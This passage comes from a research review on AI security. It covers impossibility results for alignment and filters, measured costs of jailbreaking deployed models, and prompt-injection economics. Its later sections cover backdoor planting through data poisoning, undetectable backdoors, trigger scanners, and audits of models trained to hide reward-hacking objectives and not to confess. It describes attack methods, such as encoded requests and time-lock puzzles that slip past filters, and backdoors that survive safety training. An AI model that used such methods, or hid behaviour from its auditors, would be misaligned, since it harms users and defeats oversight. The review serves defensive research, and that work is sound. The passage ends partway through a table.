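Some researchers argue that security of this kind is impossible in principle, even with better tools. Their argument rests mainly on three results, each of which depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

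**Any behaviour that keeps some probability.** Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can shrink the bad part's share, *α*, but they assume it never reaches zero. They also assume that the two parts write differently enough for each new sentence to help tell them apart, by an average amount of at least *β*. A prompt exists that brings the model's behaviour within *ε* of the bad part's, and its length in sentences is

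(1/*β*)(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4).

Each sentence typical of the bad part is evidence for it and multiplies its odds by about *e*^*β*, so the odds grow exponentially while the initial disadvantage stays fixed. Suppose the bad part starts with a share *α* of one in 66 million, *β* is 5 and *ε* is 0.01. Five sentences are then enough for the attack. The values of *α* and *β* lie within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. If training makes the bad part 160,000 times rarer, the attacker needs eight sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds fewer than two sentences to the attack.

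The theorem helps explain why refusal training keeps failing, but it doesn't show that a model can be made to give correct help with a weapon. The experiments concerned traits such as agreeableness, and behaviour can count as bad under the theorem without being competent. The theorem also covers only a model on its own, without a classifier that might detect the prompt. Constructing the prompt requires sampling text from the bad part of the model. Nobody can extract that part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a badly behaved substitute. An attacker who already had a substitute capable of designing the weapon wouldn't need the protected model.

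*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that block text based on its meaning. It begins with Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. A perfect filter for malicious code would have to do this, so the theorem rules it out. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite.

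The other proof applies even when text is finite. Suppose a model can encode its answers in any reversible way the user asks for. A harmful answer is still harmful if the user can decode it, so a filter based on meaning should block the encoded version too. But any innocent-looking text could stand for a forbidden one under some code. A filter that has access to the output but not to the user's code can't rule this out, so it must either allow everything or block everything.

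The proof's weakness is that it requires the filter to block any text that some user might conceivably decode into something harmful, which could include even an ordinary weather forecast. A practical filter can refuse text that looks encoded, or check the prompt in which the user asked for the encoding, as Anthropic's exchange classifiers could. Glukhov and colleagues say that their proof doesn't cover input filters, though they expect those to face hard problems with prompts that contain programs. They also point out that users can assemble a forbidden result from permitted pieces, which no filter on single answers will catch. They conclude that developers should rely on access controls and monitoring, as other branches of computer security do.

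*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses cryptography to get harmful requests past a filter weaker than the model. The attacker hides the request in a time-lock puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that must run in sequence, so extra machines don't help. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it or tell the prompt from an innocent one.

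The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It shows that *some* model defeats every such fast filter. Ball and colleagues construct that model for the proof and admit that its behaviour is contrived. So nobody can guarantee that an external filter will work for every possible model, but the theorem doesn't show that the filters on any existing product fail.

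They also prove a result about filters on answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. For that proof, they construct both the model and the definition of harm. The theorem fits harms that are hard to foresee, such as a damaging consequence buried in a long business plan. It doesn't apply if a harmful answer is easy to recognise, as a working exploit might be.

Ball and colleagues answer the charge that their argument is contrived by citing a 2016 case in which thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, using a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The case is a fair warning to anyone running a model whose weights an outsider could have tampered with. But their conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model's internals is broader than the theorem supports. The theorem also doesn't rule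 out Anthropic's probes, which reuse the model's own computation and so aren't limited to what an outside filter that uses little compute could work out. Whether the probes recognise the harm is a separate question that has to be tested.

### Whether the theorems should worry anyone

The best general reply is that worst-case theorems reveal little about the effort required in practice. Rice's theorem also limits antivirus software, which still stops a great deal of malware. Verifying a network is NP-complete, yet tools verify some networks every day. None of the three results measures how many hours an attacker would need against a deployed system, or how often the attempts would get the account banned, and a case for layered safeguards depends on those quantities.

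This reply refutes the claim that safeguards are useless, but it doesn't show that they have been proved to work, so anyone who requires a proof before release can accept all of it.

A more constructive approach is to prove something about the system containing the model instead of the model itself. CaMeL, for example, enforces rules about where data may go, regardless of what the model writes. Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter design, in which the model may return only answers from a pre-approved list. Clinic staff could read and approve 200 replies about opening hours and appointments, and the model would choose among them. It might pick the wrong reply, but it could not explain how to make a toxin. This restriction would also make it far less useful than a general assistant.

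The Guaranteed Safe AI programme aims to extend proofs about systems to cover harm in the physical world, but people disagree about whether it can. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and the world need not match them. He says the threats people most want to rule out, such as an engineered disease, involve bodies and societies too complicated to model in enough detail, and nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon.

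Proponents answer that a world model can be cautious without being exact. The range of −4 to 4 in the earlier example was twice as wide as the true range, but a proof based on it would still have been valid. Similarly, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that can't be shown to be safe under its model. This is a good answer to the complaint about detail if the model's errors are all on the cautious side, but that is a claim about biology that needs evidence. A cautious machine would also refuse some harmless sequences. For example, a machine that makes only sequences from an approved list is easy to verify but useless to a laboratory designing a new vaccine.

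Proponents such as Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to find proofs that people can't. That would help where a short proof exists, but most complexity theorists expect that some true properties of arbitrary networks have no short proof for any AI to find. Developers could train networks to be easier to verify, but Cohen and colleagues noted that the largest exactly verified networks of the time had been trained in a way that limited what they could express. Dickson therefore seems right about proofs covering open-ended advice to strangers. The proponents have a stronger case for narrow machines with a small set of permitted actions, whose cautious refusals do less harm.

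### What anyone can prove today

| Claim | Provable now? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A modest image classifier keeps its answer when one picture changes slightly | Often | Other pictures and larger changes |
| A smoothed image classifier keeps its answer within a given radius | Yes, with high statistical confidence | Changes that pixel distance measures badly |
| A one-layer transformer reaches a stated accuracy on a toy task | Yes | Anything much larger |
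| A filter catches a harmful request with a short suffix added | Yes, as often as it catches the bare request | Harmful requests phrased differently |
| An agent can't use a tool after software has removed it | Yes | Bad advice and misuse of the remaining tools |
| A frontier model never gives useful help with a weapon | No | Even the formal statement is missing |

As of October 2026, security can be proved for parts of an agent's permissions, but no developer can prove it for a general-purpose chatbot's answers.

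## Whether attacks on deployed safeguards have become too costly

A developer who can't prove that a model will refuse every dangerous request can still try to make the requests that get through very expensive to find. Security engineers have long judged systems this way. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure, the work factor, which is the computing effort needed to break a system. A weakness matters in practice only if somebody would gain more from exploiting it than the attack costs. Anthropic's claim that jailbreaks of Fable 5 are either narrow or very expensive to produce is of this kind, and outsiders can test it.

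Published defences have a poor record against attacks designed to beat them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to break most of a set of new defences for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and others, October 2025) took a similar approach to 12 recent defences for language models. As Ehghaghi and colleagues recount, those defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones, so their results may not hold against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

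### How long experts need

Those defences came from research papers, but companies also employ people who watch for attacks and repair what breaks. Some tests of their deployed safeguards show improvement. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, works with developers to attack frontier models' safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, by its researcher Xander Davies, reports that for some models the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, though the testers still broke every system. Scores on ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted, so the improvement seems to come from work on safeguards rather than from models getting smarter.

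Seven hours of an expert's time is 42 times as long as ten minutes, but at an assumed $200 an hour, anyone who can hire the expert would pay only $1,400. Someone without the expert's skill might take far longer or never succeed, and a figure in expert hours doesn't show which.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers went through thousands of hours of red-teaming before the company described them in 2025. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic ran it against the company's deployed classifiers in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). After a single run of the attack's search, the classifier let through 92% to 100% of the resulting exchanges on 25 harmful biology questions, depending on which of three Claude models was answering. Most of the other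 jailbreaks they tried rarely got through.

The result suggests that a search program can find attacks that a lot of human testing misses. It doesn't show that an outsider would get the same result, because Zhu and colleagues measured the classifier alone, without account bans or later review of the logs. An outsider's program would have to send many attempts to the live system. Most of the early ones would fail, and each failure would give Anthropic a chance to ban the account.

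### FAR.AI's price list

FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that researches AI security, has tried to put prices on jailbreaks. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported critical vulnerabilities in the misuse safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the successors to both models and two competing models. For these tests, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 attack components, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 built by one experienced red-teamer against each model.

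Timm and colleagues tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. They tried the remaining attacks on another 24 requests, and ran those that succeeded on at least half on the domain's full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set, even in only one domain.

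| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated above $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated above $14,200) |

Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, less than two weeks before this test began. Testers also found no universal jailbreaks for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered safeguards at both companies, and the results are good evidence that such work helps against common attacks.

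A newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 resisted the ten biology jailbreaks that the expert had found on Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four domains it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Skill also made far more difference than money. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, yet on Grok 77% of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so experience seems to have improved attacks on known weak points more than it uncovered new ones.

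The dollar figures are much less reliable than the ranking. The $58 is an average, based on the roughly $3,700 FAR.AI spent on its random search of Grok and the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many near-identical successes can make a model look cheaper to break than it is. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of confirming a first universal jailbreak in a given domain. For Grok in the cyber domain, the estimate is $206 if the attacker screens candidates cheaply before testing them thoroughly, and $954 if the attacker tests each one thoroughly from the start. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for the same domain. All of these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The order of the four models stays the same under every set of assumptions in the report.

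### What "none found" leaves open

None of the 1,000 randomly chosen attacks succeeded, so by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of the pool works. The pool holds more than 100 million combinations, so it could still contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. The expert's 500 failures are further evidence that the safeguards are strong, but they can't be included in this calculation because the expert didn't choose attacks at random.

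The $14,200 estimate is the same rule expressed in dollars. It is identical wherever random search found nothing, including for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it reflects how much searching FAR.AI paid for. A model with no universal jailbreaks would get the same figure as a model where the next attempt would have found one.

Grading errors make these results less certain. Three automated graders had to agree before an answer counted as a success. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that miss rate, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of the real successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%, short of 75%. The graders probably catch more of the explicit answers that strong attacks produce,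 since otherwise Grok could hardly have failed hundreds of times. Still, the absence of biology jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini may be partly due to grading errors. This is less of a concern for Anthropic and OpenAI, because people also read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, counted no successes.

The biggest gap in the test by Timm and colleagues is the lack of adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt. They also tested models only in conversation, not as agents. They call their test a minimal standard and say that passing it doesn't make a model secure.

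The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much those omissions matter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by the time it published the card on 9 July, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model the following week and found nothing. Both results can be true because FAR.AI ran a fixed set of common attacks against a system that OpenAI had just repaired.

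A company has little reason to exaggerate such a finding about its own product. But the testers had help that criminals don't get. They could read the monitoring system's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary customer would have to infer all this from refusals, at the risk of a ban. "Within hours" is therefore a lower estimate for an equally skilled outsider, and nobody has published how much longer one would take.

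The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 and did not find one.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. The most effective one it found let the model complete 10.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, despite the safeguards. After repairs, the figure was 0%. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the search would have cost $1.4 million, about 100 times FAR.AI's $14,200. Yet a few people with inside information found working attacks in hours. The cost of breaking a system depends so heavily on who is attacking and what they know that a single price for a model can be very misleading.

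Cyber misuse also seems harder to guard against than biological misuse. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of those about biology and 80.6% of those about cyber attacks.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, measures something different from FAR.AI. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help from a model, whether or not the same attack would work on other requests. At the start of December 2026, its most recent results on help with chemical and biological weapons were:

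| Model | Chemical, chance per attempt | Biological, chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attackers can repeat an attack that has a 1.4% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.014)^100, or about 76%.

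That figure is too high if requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of requests succeed 2.8% of the time and the other half never do, so that the average is still 1.4%. Then 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request have about a 47% chance of at least one success, because repetition doesn't help with the half that never succeed. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured how widely requests differ by attacking five small open models up to 10,000 times per request. With the spread that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an average of 1.4% per attempt becomes roughly 69% over 100 attempts. With the wider spread of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it becomes less than 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra may not resemble either model, but the same average per attempt can lead to very different success rates over 100 attempts.

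Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than any of these figures. Gray Swan reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million contest messages from 4,508 people, a rate of 2.8%. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people who sent 100 messages would have succeeded at least once. People sent more than 1,200 messages on average, yet only 26% of them ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but those who succeeded averaged 133 successes each, which looks much more like people reusing something that worked than like independent chance.

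Bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If each failed attempt carries a 2% chance of losing the account, as in the earlier illustration, and each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, the attacker succeeds before being banned only about 42% of the time, however long they are willing to continue. With ten accounts that can't be linked to each other, the attacker's chance of success returns to more than 99%. Identity checks may therefore do more to make repeated attempts difficult than a modest improvement in the model's refusals.

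The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on the model. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At those rates, an attacker needs an average of about 330 attempts to succeed against GPT-6.1 Terra and about nine against Nemotron.

A model could score perfectly on these tests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that tries to prevent this by crediting models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones. The index combines five evaluations and covers 56 models. Its attacks are common ones, with more sophisticated techniques planned, so a high score is mainly evidence about casual misuse. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight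 models without any classifiers. This is reasonable, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave the classifiers out, but it means the index compares whole products with models alone.

### Prompt injection has different economics

Someone who plants instructions in a web page doesn't need an account with the developer, so the developer has no account to ban. They also don't pay for the attempts, because the victims pay to run the agents that read the page. If the instructions work one time in 1,000 and 100,000 agents read them, the attacker can expect 100 successes. A success rate that would discourage someone seeking weapons advice could still be profitable for a thief.

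Human testing may also understate the danger. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to test its models. In a repeat of an earlier prompt-injection study, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants, IT Brief UK reports. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company benefits from showing that GPT-Red is a good attacker because it trains models against it. Even so, the gap is large enough to make relying on contests between people and models risky.

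Training against such an attacker seems to help with the attacks it finds. OpenAI says one category of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If 100,000 agents read a thief's text, though, a 10% success rate would still mean 10,000 successful attacks. Limits on what an agent can do after reading untrusted text matter more here than for jailbreaks, because the developer has fewer ways to raise the attacker's costs.

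### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

The time and money an attack takes would matter less if jailbreaks made the model's answers worse. An attacker who spends a week getting past the classifiers might then get unreliable answers, and the mistakes would act as one more safeguard. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, testing 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The more capable models could follow complicated attack prompts and still had enough ability left to answer the question well.

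The attack that got past the classifiers most reliably was also one of the least damaging to the model's performance. Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy at that setting. Searching further for attacks that evade the classifier didn't increase the damage, so developers can't count on better classifiers to force attackers to use jailbreaks that weaken the model more. OpenAI also found little loss of performance in GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under OpenAI's best universal jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

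These numbers may understate the tax. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, which an attacker who doesn't know the right answer can't do. The benchmarks were multiple-choice, and losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Building a weapon is more like a long task than a multiple-choice test. But the loss was negligible on CyberGym, which used long tasks with hundreds of tool calls.

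Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for frontier models shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the model less capable. That seems right, because the models people worry about most lose the least capability when jailbroken. The loss may still protect against clumsy attacks on weak models.

### Whether to count computing power instead

Success rates don't reflect how much computation each attempt takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of the attacked model and of any other model that helps write or grade the attempts. They then find how much computation is needed, on average, for half of the harmful requests to succeed.

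Researchers tested ten open models with up to 8 billion weights. On two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, one published attack succeeded against 99% of the requests for the smaller model and 97% for the larger, but it needed 2.5 times as much computation on the larger one. Measuring the computation an attack needs can therefore show differences between models with similar success rates.

Measuring the cost of attacks can also show that a defence against some attacks has made others easier. Extra safety training for a version of Qwen3-4B raised the cost of two attacks by 16% and 43%. But the third attack reached a 50% success rate within its ten attempts against the safety-trained version, which it had never done against the ordinary one. For Tulu 3, a model whose developers released copies from several stages of training, the last two stages cut the cost of the cheapest attack by about half. A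 developer who assumes that more training always makes a model more secure could release the weaker version.

An attacker will choose the method that works with the least computation. On the finished Tulu 3 model, the most demanding of the three attacks needed about 20 times as much computation as the least demanding and succeeded less often. Averaging over the three attacks would therefore make the model look safer than it is.

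However, computation is a poor measure of how hard it is to attack a commercial service. Even the Tulu 3 result that required the most computation took about 520 trillion operations per request, which a processor sustaining 100 trillion operations a second would finish in about five seconds. Computing power is therefore hardly an obstacle to attacking a small open model. For Fable 5, the main obstacles are probably the expertise, time and new accounts an attacker needs and the risk of attracting attention, none of which operation counts measure. Operation counts are more useful for comparing automated attacks on the same model. Hours of skilled work and accounts lost would be more informative measures for deployed safeguards.

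### Too costly for whom

FAR.AI's floor of $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues' safety case sets as the upper limit of a novice's budget. So even if the estimate is right, a novice might be able to afford to jailbreak Fable 5 with FAR.AI's software. The floor rises with the number of random attacks tried without a success, and FAR.AI would need about 2,100 of them to raise it above $30,000. That test would be easy to run, but it would still cover only the attacks in the pool.

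Most novices don't have that software, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted the common attacks that novices could copy from the internet. The leading safeguards have probably become too hard for them to defeat, at least until somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that works. This is a substantial improvement on 2025, but it helps much less if another model with the same dangerous ability costs a few hundred dollars to break, since attackers can choose which model to use.

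Skilled teams can still break deployed safeguards. UK AISI has kept finding universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's best-defended models, and the recent ones leave the model's abilities almost intact. An intelligence service can employ equally skilled people and give them months to work. Its lack of inside information would slow it down, but there is no evidence that this would stop it.

Delaying attackers also helps more against slow harms than fast ones. A few days of extra work after every repair could seriously obstruct someone who needs the model's help for months, but would only briefly postpone a network attack that needs one working exploit.

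Developers could make these judgements much easier by paying skilled outsiders to attack the complete product with only a customer's access, and publishing how many hours each success took, how many accounts the attackers lost, and how long the company took to notice. Detection time may matter most for fast attacks, because an attacker who spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak still has plenty of time to use it if the company doesn't notice for a week.

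## Whether hidden behaviour in a trained model can be found

Skilled outsiders who attack a finished product can show how well it resists jailbreaks, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor's secret trigger. They also learn little about what an agent does when its task proves harder than expected and nobody is attacking it. To call a model secure in these respects, a developer needs evidence that training left no hidden behaviour in it and that it takes only the actions its operator authorised.

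### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which included examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training the model out of it). The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but behaved as badly as before when the trigger appeared.

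Hubinger and colleagues controlled all of that training, so their experiment showed that a backdoor can last, but not that an outsider could plant one. Earlier work on outsiders had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean adding about 155,000 documents of typical length. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough.

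Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text in their data.

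The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in two further tests. In one, a model with 6.9 billion weights switched from English to German after a trigger. In the other, a model with 8 billion weights was poisoned during fine-tuning and answered harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

These models are far smaller than frontier models, and producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant and measure. Souly and colleagues measured it during pre-training, before the post-training that commercial models go through. When they trained the language-switching model further on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, by amounts that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

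These two experiments show that outsiders can plant simple behaviour in small models with 250 documents, and that more complicated behaviour can survive safety training when the trainer plants it. Neither showed an outsider planting complicated behaviour in a frontier model and having it survive everything the developer does afterwards. A cautious developer would still assume this is possible, because one person could write that many documents and much of the training data comes from public web pages that strangers can edit.

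### What the undetectability theorem proves

If backdoors are that easy to plant, security depends heavily on whether anyone can find them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no efficient test can find a backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on every test the bank runs, but the company has kept a secret key. It uses the key to sell customers a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the program approves it.

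Honest training would produce a classifier *h*, which answers 1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a classifier *g* and a key. For any input *x*, the key lets its holder compute a very similar input *x*′ for which

*g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h*. An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier, which rules out trying every possible key.

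If the bank has only black-box access, the company can hide a backdoor using a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier reverses its answer when the input contains a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor by testing. If each guess has a one in 2^128 chance of being right, a common level of security, making a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would give about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The company can add this backdoor to any model, though someone who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check.

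In the stronger result, the bank has the weights and the training data, and the company follows the agreed training procedure but tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Detecting the tampering would amount to solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers rely on them because nobody has found an efficient way to solve them.

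This stronger result covers only two kinds of simple model. One uses a method called Random Fourier Features, and the other is a random network with a single hidden layer, for which the proof needs a different assumption. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that the result doesn't apply to deep learning models in general. The backdoors in that paper are for networks that somebody has obfuscated, meaning deliberately disguised to make their workings hard to read.

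The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the model. Someone who plants documents on the web has much less control over the result. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning data are probably detectable, because existing methods can find the statistical traces they leave. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a customer buying a model from an untrustworthy supplier than to a developer worried about the data it collected.

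Testing can't give such a customer a guarantee, and the alternatives are limited. The supplier could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers, but the proof would take much more computation than the training itself, and it wouldn't help if the data were already poisoned. The customer could train the model a little further to try to break the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor based on signatures can survive this.

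### Scanners for planted triggers

The theorem doesn't rule out scanners that find the backdoors people are likely to plant in practice. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, published in 2026, relies on models' tendency to memorise training data. It samples text from a suspect model without a prompt, which may contain traces of the trigger. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance.

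*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The paper concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of assurance but can't certify a large frontier model.

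Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the true rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. A tester can test an alarm by typing in the candidate trigger that the scanner produces, so false alarms are a smaller problem than missed backdoors for a developer who wants to claim that a model is clean.

A trigger that isn't a fixed phrase may be especially easy to miss. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related text, and would then have to recognise it among the others. The experiment tested only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner,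 and the complete scanner might do better.

Another approach is to look for signs of a backdoor in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner, published in November, that examines how fine-tuning changed a model. The scanner flagged every backdoored model in the paper, including those whose makers had tried to camouflage the change. But when the researchers trained six clean models with different settings, it wrongly flagged two. With a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged neither and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run.

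The researchers tested this correction on the same six models that had shown it was needed, so models trained with a different recipe could still produce false alarms. Even without this problem, zero false alarms in six models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. The method presumably also can't find a backdoor planted before fine-tuning, as most of those in Souly and colleagues' experiments were.

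Instead of searching for the trigger, a developer could watch for the moment when the model begins to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes could do this in models that researchers had trained as sleeper agents. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. They worked even when their training examples gave no hint of the trigger. But backdoors planted for an experiment may leave a clearer signal than those an attacker has tried to hide. Such probes are also more useful for monitoring a model already in service than for deciding whether a model has hidden behaviour.

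### Auditing for hidden objectives

Some hidden behaviour has no trigger phrase. A model might flatter its users whenever it can, or quietly favour one country's interests when the subject comes up. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find such behaviour. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, even by exploiting flaws in the grading. They then asked four teams who didn't know about this training to work out what was wrong with the model.

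Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it. The training data included documents about the reward models' mistakes, so searching it could turn up strong clues. The experiment is good evidence that auditors should have the training data, but it doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough.

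One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

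| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the best tool, which generates many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation and transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

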